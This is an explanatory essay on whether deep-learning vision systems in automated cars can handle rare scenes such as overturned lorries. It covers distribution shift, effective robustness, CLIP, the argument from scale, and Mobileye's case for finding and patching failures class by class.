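# Can deep-learning vision handle rare scenes, and how much do reliability claims depend on hand-picked cases?

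## What a rare scene is, and what it means to generalise to one

A perception system turns a machine's sensor data, today mostly camera images, into a description of what is present and where. In a car with automated driving functions, it identifies the vehicles, people, lane markings and obstacles on which later decisions depend. Engineers now build most perception systems with deep learning, in which a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. These systems do well on ordinary scenes, but their behaviour on rare or new ones is much harder to predict. Researchers disagree about whether developers can fix that and how to tell if they have.

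An overturned lorry on a motorway shows the difficulty of rare scenes. On 1 June 2020, a delivery lorry rolled over on National Highway 1 in Taiwan at about 6:35 in the morning, and nine minutes later a Tesla drove into it. *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (Taiwan News, 2020) reports that the Tesla's driver told police he had set Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance function, to 110 kilometres per hour and had expected it to slow down or stop for any obstacle. The car held its speed, and although he braked at the last second, it ploughed halfway into the cargo area. The lorry's driver had been standing 25 to 30 metres behind the wreck to warn traffic and had to get out of the way, according to *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck* (Taiwan English News). Both men escaped serious injury. Both reports rely on the Tesla driver's word that Autopilot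 was on.

### How a model learns, and what its accuracy measures

To train an image model, people collect pictures and label each with the right answer, such as the word "lorry" or an outline around the lorry. The model starts with random parameters and produces answers for a small batch of pictures. A formula called the loss scores how wrong those answers are. Software then computes the gradient, which shows which way to change each parameter to lower the loss, and moves every parameter a small step that way. After millions of these steps, the model gets most of the training pictures right.

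Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, distinguish the risk a developer wants to lower from the risk that training lowers. For a model f, an image x with label y, and a loss L, the developer wants a low risk, R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))], which is the expected loss over everything the model could encounter. Nobody can compute this, so training lowers the empirical risk, (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)), which is the average loss over the n examples collected.

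Developers check a trained model on a test set, which is made up of pictures they kept out of training. If those pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, high accuracy on them is good evidence of high accuracy on further pictures from that source, but no evidence about other sources. Wiles and colleagues say it is unclear why a model trained on one distribution should do well on another, and give the example of hospitals whose equipment stains cell images differently. Average accuracy also barely reflects how a model handles rare scenes. Suppose a test set holds 100,000 motorway pictures, and one of them shows a lorry on its side. If one model finds the lorry and another misses it, but they perform equally well on the other pictures, their accuracy differs by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

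### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Sometimes only the appearance changes, as when there is fog or low sun in the lens but the contents of the road are familiar. Sometimes the proportions of known types change. Overturned lorries might be one picture in ten million in the training data and far more frequent on an exposed bridge in winter. Wiles and colleagues call this low-data drift. Sometimes a type appears that was absent from the training data, which they treat as the limiting case of the same drift, with the proportion at zero.

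They add a mechanism that helps explain why an unfamiliar combination of familiar things can cause trouble. In a spurious correlation, two attributes usually occur together in the training data but not in the data the model meets in use. If most hearts in the training data are red and most ellipses are blue, a model that should learn shape may learn colour instead, because colour is easier. Lorries in photographs are nearly always upright, so training does little to make a model learn to recognise a lorry independently of its orientation.

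Real scenes mix these shifts, as when there is a wreck on an unlit road in fog. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the categories of Wiles and colleagues but studies them in combination, which is closer to such a scene than any single shift would be.

### Rare and out-of-distribution are different things

A rare scene type is a recurring kind of situation that makes up a tiny share of all scenes. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that a particular training dataset has few or no examples of, so a scene can be rare in the world without being out-of-distribution. For example, if a developer adds 50,000 pictures of overturned lorries to the training data, the scene is no longer out-of-distribution, but it is still just as rare on the road.

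"Corner case" is the industry's term for a rare and difficult situation. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines it as an image x with label y whose joint probability under the training data is near zero, P(x, y) ≈ 0. Earlier researchers listed corner cases by what people find odd or hard. One of those lists counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler, which drive the car themselves under set conditions, operate only in traffic jams.

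Common things can also lie outside what a model has learned. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. They argue that an everyday object can count as out-of-distribution for such a model when it has little to do with the main subject of the picture, or when it appears in a deformed or otherwise atypical form. Collecting very rare categories does not guarantee a real shift from the training data, which outsiders usually cannot inspect.

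Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, avoid that obstacle with a definition that doesn't refer to the training data. They use the similarity that a vision-language model computes between a picture and a phrase. For each model, they set a threshold that about 5% of 2,000 ordinary reference images would exceed for at least one phrase in the benchmark. A concept counts as out-of-distribution for that model when the picture's similarity to its own phrase does not exceed the threshold. On this measure, none of 37 models recognised 80% of the 30,752 benchmark images. The definition is practical, but if "out-of-distribution" means that the model does not recognise something, then models fail out of distribution by definition, and we can't use it to test whether a model generalises to an unfamiliar scene. A definition based on training data is harder to apply but leaves that question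 open.

A model can also learn a scene badly even when the scene is in its training data. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) explain that each training step estimates the gradient from a random batch of data. When only one example in a million carries the information that matters for safety, almost every batch contains no such examples, and the estimate is mostly noise. They prove that the variance of this estimate is at least 1/p times that of an estimate from the critical examples alone, where p is the share of critical examples. If p is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large.

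The proof assumes that ordinary data contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that critical examples produce gradients of the same typical size as the rest. Liu and Feng defend the second assumption mainly for the start of training, when the parameters are still random. But the first assumption is least plausible at that stage, because the network still has nearly everything to learn from ordinary data. They say that neither assumption is strictly required in practice, and the direction of the effect seems right even if the exact factor is not. Their figures for the size of the problem do not depend on the theorem. They report that imbalances in safety-critical driving perception often exceed a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods usually handle less than a thousand to one. In a longer preprint of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) also describe driving data as open-ended,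 meaning that some classes have no samples at all, in addition to those with few.

### Four ways for a scene to be rare

A scene may be rare because it contains an unusual object, such as an animal absent from the training data or an aeroplane on a road. The viewing conditions may be unusual, as when glare washes out half the frame. Familiar objects may also be arranged in an unusual way, as with the overturned lorry, or carry an unusual meaning. For example, a row of cones can close a lane, and a perception system that detects every cone correctly may still describe the lane as open.

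Existing taxonomies cover most kinds of rare scene. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) ranks corner cases by how complex they are to detect. Its levels run from outlying pixels, through changes of weather or place, new objects and odd scenes, to scenarios that unfold over a sequence of images. None of these levels specifically concerns what a scene means. This is a gap, because more pictures of cones will not by themselves teach a system what a particular row of cones is for.

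The scene in Taiwan was probably rare because of the lorry's position, not the viewing conditions. The lorry had overturned, so its roof faced traffic where the rear doors should have been. Lorries are among the most common things on a motorway, and Gizmodo Australia, in *Tesla Model 3 Drives Straight Into Overturned Truck* (2020), described broad daylight and clear weather. Schmidt and colleagues point out that whether such a scene is a corner case depends on the model, because known objects in odd places act like unknown objects for a model that relies on location but cause no difficulty for one that does not.

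Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, measured how much an object's pose affected Google's image classifier Inception-v3. They rendered 3D computer models of 30 objects from traffic settings, such as school buses and fire engines. From common viewpoints, the classifier named the objects correctly 83% of the time. When the researchers turned and shifted the objects at random, it was right in 3.09% of the samples for the median object. It also failed on real photographs of objects in odd poses, including an overturned school bus.

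Many of the random poses would never occur on a road, and the classifier is old, so 3% is not an estimate of any system's accuracy in traffic. The experiment does show that a model can recognise an object very well in its usual poses and fail to recognise it when it is tipped over.

The scene has also recurred, this time in the dark. At about 2:30 a.m. on 5 May 2021, a Tesla struck an overturned articulated lorry on a freeway in Fontana, California, and the Tesla's driver died (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla driver in fatal California crash had posted videos of himself*, 2021).

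### Failing to see and failing to respond

An automated car works in stages. Perception describes the scene, prediction estimates where things will move, and planning chooses a path and a speed. If the car fails to see a lorry, the description omits it or labels it as something harmless. The car can also fail to respond, driving on even though the lorry is in the description. Someone watching from the roadside couldn't tell which failure had occurred.

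Taiwan News gathered explanations of both kinds. One Tesla owner guessed that the sensors could not detect the lorry's odd shape, and others suspected the white paint or reflected sunlight, all of which would be failures to see. A car expert said that Tesla's automatic braking acted only for moving vehicles and merely gave a prompt for stationary ones, which would be a failure to respond. Police were still investigating. The two failures need different remedies, because training on new pictures of overturned lorries would not fix a braking rule that excludes stationary vehicles.

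The Fontana crash is just as hard to classify. Police first said that a preliminary investigation had found Autopilot engaged, then corrected themselves and said they had made no final determination, according to Claims Journal, in *Tesla Crash Victim Lauded ‘Full Self-Driving’ in Videos on Tiktok* (2021). The Wall Street Journal later reported in a video, transcribed on VoiceTube, that Autopilot was on. In the video, an expert suggests the system had no training pictures of an overturned double trailer and "just didn't know what it was". Tesla says the car began to brake before impact. If so, some part of the system detected an obstacle, and missing pictures might explain a delay but not a complete failure to detect it.

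Internal data can settle such questions. For a similar crash near Los Angeles in 2021, the newspaper obtained raw data from an anonymous hacker. One camera picked up a crashed pickup truck, another did not, and the car hit the truck at full speed without recognising it. Investigators seldom publish that much data. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, counted 211 crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path, with 14 deaths. Its explanation of their severity groups "obstacle detection and/or forward path planning" together, so the total doesn't show how many crashes were failures of vision.

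Some dangers fit neither description. Schmidt and colleagues give the rule of driving slowly past parked cars because a child may step out. There is no child for the camera to detect yet, so the remedy is to drive differently.

### Cases, patches and claims

A hand-identified case is a failure or test scenario that people chose, named or searched for, rather than drew at random from actual use. The overturned lorry became one as soon as engineers could watch the Taiwan video. A patch is a change that developers make to remove an identified failure. They can add training pictures, write new code, edit a map, or narrow the operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle may operate).

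A patch transfers if it also reduces failures it was not made for. Training on pictures of overturned lorries should help a network recognise overturned lorries, but whether it helps with a caravan on its roof has to be tested. In an early experiment, Alcorn and colleagues added odd poses of their 30 objects to the training data, and the network still did not generalise well to other objects of the same classes. Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, a case stops being a corner case once it enters the training data, but this implies nothing about similar cases that were not added.

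A reliability claim is a public statement that a system fails no more often than some stated or implied rate. One clip in the Wall Street Journal video includes the claim that a Tesla already drives itself more safely than a person, which implies a rate without giving it. A rate needs a denominator, such as miles driven, and a collection of known failures has none. The newspaper matched 222 of more than 1,000 crash reports to state records and found 31 in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not stop or yield for an obstacle. This gives a share of the matched crashes, but not how often Autopilot misses an obstacle. Measuring that rate directly would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, according to Liu and Feng, which is one reason why developers and regulators use a scenario catalogue, a fixed list of situations in which they test a system before approval or release.

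Views on whether deep learning can give reliable perception differ on three questions. The first is whether broad training helps models handle types of scene that the training data left out. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found that recent models scored near the ceiling on older tests with shifted images, but could not tell from those scores whether the models generalise or had met the same distortions in training. Other researchers look for effective robustness, meaning accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. The second question is whether a patch for one kind of failure also helps with others. If it does not, and if the risk has a heavy tail, with a large share coming from very many kinds of event that are each rare, developers could go on patching for a long time with little effect on the total risk. The third question is whether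 reliability claims measure how often a system fails in use or how it does on cases that somebody picked.

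## The view that broad training data will cover rare scenes

Some researchers and developers expect rare scenes to become less of a problem as training data grow larger and more varied. They think a model trained on enough kinds of pictures will cope with an overturned lorry even if no engineer anticipated one. They draw partly on the history of AI research and partly on experiments with image classifiers, which gave their view little support at first but more later.

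### The argument from scale

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods built on what people know about a task. Researchers usually work as if their available computation were fixed, in which case adding their own knowledge brings the quickest gains. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. The hand-built knowledge helps at first, then stops helping, and can make the added computation harder to use because it complicates the method.

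Sutton's examples include chess, where a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997 while most researchers were trying to encode human understanding of the game, and Go, where the same thing happened 20 years later. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs that searched for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed local features, but have since replaced them with neural networks that have very little knowledge of vision built in. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only methods that can discover the world's complexity, because that complexity is endless. By this reasoning, engineers who list rare road scenes and train for each one are repeating the chess researchers' mistake.

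The comparison with games is limited because a Go program can use extra computation to gain experience by playing against itself, whereas footage of real wrecks has to come from the road. Sutton is also concerned with a method's overall performance, and a driving system could improve greatly overall while its rarest failures stayed as common as before.

### End-to-end driving models

Tesla and the British company Wayve apply the argument to driving. Both develop end-to-end models, in which one neural network turns camera images into a path or steering and braking commands, with no hand-written rules between perception and planning. Such a network can learn largely from recordings of people driving.

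Training on recorded driving is attractive for rare scenes because nobody has to name them. In a conventional system, engineers choose which classes of object perception can report, and people label pictures accordingly. A network trained on recordings uses what the driver did as the label. If a driver slowed down and steered round an overturned lorry, the recording already contains a good response to it, even if nobody at the company knows the clip exists. The same applies to scenes that are rare because of what they mean. Drivers change lanes when a row of cones closes theirs, so a network that imitates them has some chance of learning what the cones are for. Since nobody labels the clips by hand, the training set can grow as fast as the fleet records.

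More recordings do not remove the problem Liu and Feng described, where the few examples that matter get lost among ordinary ones during training. An end-to-end model can also be harder to diagnose after a crash, because there may be no list of detected objects to inspect. Experiments are needed to tell whether broader data makes up for these problems, but outsiders cannot retrain a company's driving model on half its data to see what changes. Researchers can do that with image classifiers, so the controlled evidence comes from experiments on those.

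### How far accuracy fell on new photographs

Much of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million photographs for training. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels in the same way. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% across a wide range of models. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field.

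Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy. Chance could account for about one percentage point with a test set of that size. If researchers had tuned their models to the old test pictures over the years, the newest models should have gained least on the new pictures, but each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. The remaining explanation was a difference between the two sets of pictures, and Recht and colleagues suggest that the new ones were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

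For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked people to photograph household objects at home, with instructions that randomly varied the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. The resulting test set has 50,000 images and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. On those classes, performance dropped by 40% to 45%. This test is closer to the case of the overturned lorry, because the objects are ordinary and often easy to see, but in unusual positions.

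Unlike Sutton, Barbu and colleagues conclude that scale is not enough, because of rare events and biases in the data. They cite earlier evidence that performance rises with the logarithm of dataset size, so going from one million to ten million pictures brings the same gain as going from ten million to a hundred million.

### Effective robustness

A more accurate model usually does better on shifted pictures too, so its score on them doesn't show whether it copes with the shift unusually well. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second still scores higher on the shifted pictures, but it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5. They therefore define the effective robustness of a model f as

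ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test. The function β gives the expected shifted accuracy of a baseline model with the same ordinary accuracy. It comes from fitting a line to the two accuracies of many baseline models.

Recht and colleagues fitted a simple version of β for ImageNet-V2, their rebuilt test set. With accuracies in per cent, it is the line β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2. ResNet-152, a widely used network, scored 78.3% on the original test, so the line gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% for ImageNet-V2. The network actually scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness is a negligible 0.3 points. A straight line cannot hold at high accuracies, because it would give a perfect model only 90.8% on the new pictures. Taori and colleagues avoid this by first replacing each accuracy a, written as a fraction,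 with ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions. Some conditions were natural shifts, made of unaltered photographs from another source, and others were synthetic, such as added noise or simulated fog. Developers had used techniques meant to improve robustness on 86 of the models. Most of these techniques gave no effective robustness on the natural shifts, even when they worked well on the synthetic ones.

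Training on larger and more varied data was the only measure that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not help much. A Google network trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with the 8.6 expected from the baseline trend. Another network trained on the same images showed no benefit. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, some models with extra data gained up to 29 points, but others gained much less. Taori and colleagues judged that even a thousand times more data was far from closing the gaps, and that robustness would probably need new algorithms.

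They also trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, some as small as one thirty-second of the full set. Accuracy fell on both tests, but the networks stayed on the line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in over 3,000 trained models, on tasks that included satellite images and wildlife-camera photographs. For 219 models tested on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a line fitted on a similarly stretched scale explained 99.6% of the variation in ImageNet-V2 accuracy. Older methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same lines as deep networks.

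This partly supports the case for scale, because whatever raises accuracy on ordinary pictures tends to raise it on shifted ones too, even if nobody has studied the shift. But more data of the same kind only moves a model up the same trend line, so the gap between the two accuracies shrinks slowly. A fleet that records another million hours on roads it has already covered is mostly adding data of the same kind.

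Higher accuracy on familiar data does not always bring higher accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from a new one. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes a worse case, in which higher accuracy on familiar data can go with lower accuracy on new data. This can happen when models memorise wrongly labelled training data and the new images differ in irrelevant features, and scaling up can strengthen the effect. Wrong labels are plausible in driving data, because recordings of human driving include bad driving.

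### CLIP and the gap it closed

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported results well above the line for CLIP, a model from OpenAI. CLIP was trained on 400 million images from the web, each paired with the text that accompanied it. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Each training step uses 32,768 pairs and adjusts both networks to make each image's numbers more similar to those of its own text and less similar to those of the other texts.

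CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a lorry", and picking the most similar phrase. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on the task's labelled pictures. The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet. For a model with that accuracy, Recht and colleagues' line predicts a score of 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4% on ImageNet-V2. CLIP scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness is 5.7 points. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP models shrank the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75% over seven natural shifts.

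The accuracies below are percentages from their comparison. "Noisy Student" is the Google network trained with 300 million extra images, and ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white drawings.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 88.3 | 80.2 | 68.5 | 74.7 | 47.6 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 72.3 | 88.9 | 60.2 |
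| CLIP, adapted to ImageNet | 85.4 | 75.9 | 66.2 | 84.2 | 57.4 |

Effective robustness can make a zero-shot model look better than it is. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures, which by itself makes its drop in accuracy on other datasets look smaller. On ImageNet-V2 it was still 10 points less accurate than Noisy Student. CLIP was more accurate than Noisy Student on ObjectNet, although it was 12 points behind on ImageNet. About 2.3 of its points on ObjectNet came from using that dataset's own class names, but it would have led without them. ObjectNet varies rotation and background at random, so this result bears most directly on familiar objects in unfamiliar positions.

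The last row of the table gives the view less support. Radford and colleagues left CLIP's image network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of it with ImageNet's labelled pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, which they equate with about three years of progress, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly, so most of the effective robustness was lost. *Interpreting CLIP (2023)* reports a milder loss in later CLIP models trained further on ImageNet, which remained clearly more robust than ordinary ImageNet models. A developer who trains a broad model further on the company's own road images could similarly lose some of its robustness.

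CLIP was also weak where its training data were thin. It correctly identified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an old and easy test, and did worse than one of the simplest methods applied directly to the pixels. When Radford and colleagues searched the training data, they found almost no images resembling those digits. They also report that CLIP could be close to guessing on tasks its training data were unlikely to include, such as judging the distance to the nearest car in a photograph.

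### Why CLIP was more robust

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so its success did not show that broad training data was the reason. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022): the number of training images, the kinds of images, the use of text in training, the use of phrases in classification, and the loss function that compares pairs.

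To isolate the effect of text, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures. They trained one model on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. For a given accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, both models had roughly the same accuracy on shifted test sets, and neither came near the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting training with CLIP's already trained text network raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

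They also tried to get the same robustness without training on the captions. They first trained a network on the images alone, using nearly 15 million Flickr photographs from the YFCC collection, on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They then trained it to classify images using the 11% of photographs whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, with that name as the label. The resulting model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, so language added very little.

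Neither the phrases used in classification nor the loss function explained the gain. To rule out the number of images, Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier finding that models trained on random subsets stay on the line. They concluded that the choice of training images accounted for nearly all of CLIP's robustness, and that text helped indirectly, because captions make it easy to assemble a varied collection without labelling it by hand. Varied recordings of human driving can also be collected easily without hand labelling.

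The experiments are convincing about language but give weaker evidence about which property of the images matters. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity, but they compared whole collections and did not vary diversity by itself. The case against size is also incomplete, since Taori and colleagues had warned that their subsets were all smaller than ImageNet and that more data might have a different effect beyond some point. Later models still fit the conclusion. According to *Interpreting CLIP*, models trained on any of six broad collections were robust to ImageNet's natural shifts, while models trained on ImageNet pictures with captions were not. The six collections ranged from about 12 million to 2 billion images.

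For driving, this favours footage from new cities, countries and seasons over more footage from the same streets. It also explains why Taori and colleagues were so pessimistic a year before CLIP. Noisy Student used 300 million extra images and CLIP used a similar number, 400 million, although Noisy Student was also trained on ImageNet itself.

### Where current models stand

Because recent models score near the ceiling on older tests, Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that should hardly ever occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. They asked 19 people in a laboratory and 58 vision models to sort the distorted pictures into 16 broad classes. Many models did poorly, but the best matched or beat the best people, whereas people had beaten the models in earlier studies of this kind. This is among the better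 recent evidence for the view, because these distortions are less likely than those in the older tests to have appeared in the models' training data.

Smaller models still lose a lot of accuracy. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a mid-sized version of CLIP that many systems still build on. It scored 66.7% on ImageNet and 60.9% on ImageNet-V2, and the second score is 7 points above what Recht and colleagues' line predicts. It averaged 57.2% over four natural shifts, but only 25.5% on images with corruptions such as noise and blur. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) similarly reports that CLIP did better than standard models under natural shifts but generally not on the benchmark's other tests. Training on a broad range of web photographs may therefore not prepare a model for a dirty lens or heavy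 snow, and a driving company would have to record those conditions as well.

Huang and colleagues mainly studied methods that adjust a model's predictions during use, based on the unlabelled pictures it sees. These methods are general in Sutton's sense because nobody tells the model what has changed. The best of more than 20 methods raised average accuracy on natural shifts to 63.0%, and another raised accuracy on corrupted pictures to 30.9%. No type of method was best for every shift.

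### What the view predicts for driving

If the argument holds for driving, models should fail less often in rare scenes as training data grow and diversify, even in types of scene that engineers never targeted. A fair test would need rare scenes that the developers had never seen. Successive versions of a driving model should fail on fewer of them, and adding data from new regions should help more than adding hours from regions already covered. Improvement only in scenes that engineers had targeted would count against the view.

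Part of the improvement would come simply from larger training sets containing more rare scenes. Suppose an overturned lorry appears in one clip out of ten million. A training set of ten million clips would contain about one example, and a set of a billion would contain about a hundred, without anyone looking for them. But a scene a thousand times rarer would probably be missing even from the larger set. For scenes like that, the model has to combine things it learned separately, such as what lorries look like and what other vehicles look like on their sides. CLIP's result on ObjectNet suggests that broad data can help with unusual positions, but its result on handwritten digits shows that a model can still fail on something simple that was missing from its data.

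A test with 10,000 pictures measures accuracy to within about a percentage point, and the models in the table were wrong on at least a tenth of the pictures in every test. Dangerous failures on the road have to be rarer than one in millions of scenes, although a car sees a hazard in many successive frames and so has more chances to detect it than a classifier has with one photograph. None of the fitted lines extends anywhere near a failure rate that low. Supporters of scale expect the improvement to continue, while Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, argues that it would come too slowly.

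## The view that failures must be found and patched class by class

Mobileye's engineers also want more data, but they think the choice of data matters more than the amount. They want to find the kinds of scene the model gets wrong, such as pedestrians whose legs are hidden, and train it on many examples of each. Tesla does this too but also relies on scale, so the two companies differ mainly over how much careful selection can add.

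### From a failure to a retrained model

The work runs in a cycle that starts when a developer notices a failure, for example because a test driver had to take over or a program found that a car's cameras and radar disagreed. Suppose a car reacted late to an overturned lorry. Engineers search their recordings for similar scenes, or have customers' cars send in new ones, and people or software then mark the lorry in each clip. The engineers add the clips to the training data and retrain the model. Finally, they test the new model on failures they fixed earlier, because retraining changes parameters throughout the network and can bring an old failure back.

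Adding selected clips also eases the problem Liu and Feng described, in which ordinary examples drown out the critical ones. If the share p of critical examples in the training data rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, their factor of 1/p falls from a million to a thousand.

### Tesla's triggers

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described the company's version of the cycle in a 2021 talk. Its engineers wrote triggers, rules that select which driving clips to collect from customers' cars. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) reports that they developed more than 200 triggers over four months, and the newsletter Dynamically Typed gives the exact number as 221, all written by hand.

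Some triggers checked for disagreement, such as between two cameras or between a camera and the radar. These can catch kinds of failure that no engineer has thought of, unless both sources make the same mistake. Other triggers checked for situations that engineers expected to be difficult, such as tunnel entrances and cars with objects on top, so somebody had to think of each situation first. Dynamically Typed jokingly suggests a 222nd trigger for switched-off traffic lights on the back of a moving lorry.

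Tesla labelled the clips using human annotators, radar readings and neural networks too large and slow to run in a car. It then put the retrained network into customers' cars in "shadow mode", where it makes predictions but does not control anything. Engineers compared its output with that of the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour, and they went through the whole cycle seven times, according to TechTalks.

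The resulting collection held about a million ten-second clips and took up 1.5 petabytes, according to NVIDIA, which supplied the processors for Tesla's training computer. That is about 2,800 hours of driving, or some 4,500 clips per trigger. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, covers 2,800 hours in about four minutes, so Tesla was keeping a tiny fraction of what its cars' cameras captured. NVIDIA also says that Tesla ran the network through these scenes repeatedly until it made no mistakes. A network could meet that standard and still fail on any kind of scene that the triggers missed.

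Developers have since automated more of the search. By 2022, Mobileye's engineers could type a description of a rare scene and get thousands of matching results within seconds from 200 petabytes of recordings, according to Intel, its parent company. One example was a low sun that looks like a traffic light. This is quicker than writing a trigger, but a person still has to think of the description. Mobileye's newest tool, presented in May 2026, also generates the descriptions.

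### Mobileye's argument that scale is too slow

In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) explain why Mobileye, which Shashua co-founded and leads as chief executive, built the tool. They accept Sutton's claim that general methods win in the end, but argue that this will take too long for driving. They had made a related argument in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), which described cases where an end-to-end system needs exponentially more examples than one built from separately trained parts.

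The new argument starts from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the performance of models of different sizes. In these formulas, loss falls roughly as n^(−α), where n is the number of training examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua put α at 0.1 or less. To cut the loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, a factor of 10,000, a developer would need at least (10⁴)^(1/0.1) = 10⁴⁰ times as much data, which is more than anyone could collect.

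A companion post, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), derives such a small exponent from two properties of driving data. The first is a heavy tail, in which the i-th most common rare scene type is assumed to have a probability pᵢ proportional to i^(−b), with b greater than 1. The second is that a driver can often respond correctly in several ways, such as changing lanes or slowing down, but a recording contains only one of them.

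Over T training steps, a model trains on scenes of type i about pᵢT times, and each time its parameters move in the right direction. Common scenes also push the parameters at random, even after the model has learned all it can from them, because the recorded response varies from clip to clip. These random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only as √T. In a model with d-dimensional inputs, the part that interferes with any one rare type is about √(T/d). The signal exceeds this noise only when pᵢT is larger than √(T/d), which requires T to be at least about 1/(d·pᵢ²), so a scene type that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many training steps.

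If the model has learned every type up to number i, its remaining error ε is the total probability of the rarer types, which is proportional to i^(1−b). Writing pᵢ in terms of ε gives a training length T proportional to ε^(−2b/(b−1)). The error therefore falls as T^(−(b−1)/(2b)), and for b = 1.25 the exponent is 0.25/2.5 = 0.1.

### How far the argument holds

The posts do not measure b for driving scenes. They use 1.25, a value that produces the exponent they are meant to explain, and the result is very sensitive to b. The table below gives the extra data needed for a 10,000-fold cut in error at three values of b. The last two columns leave out the noise from common scenes and assume that a model learns a scene type after seeing it a fixed number of times, which changes the exponent to (b−1)/b.

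| b | Exponent with noise | Extra data | Exponent without noise | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.10 | 10⁴⁰ times | 0.20 | 10²⁰ times |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 10²⁴ times | 0.33 | 10¹² times |
| 2 | 0.25 | 10¹⁶ times | 0.50 | 10⁸ times |

The columns without noise are probably the better guide to perception, because whether an overturned lorry is present has only one right answer, even if there are several acceptable ways to drive round it. The argument from ambiguous responses therefore applies mainly to end-to-end models that imitate drivers, and much less to networks trained on labelled objects. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list extra perception tasks among the ways to make the training signal less noisy. But even without noise, a tail with b = 1.25 would require 10²⁰ times as much data, so scale alone would still be too slow if the tail is that heavy.

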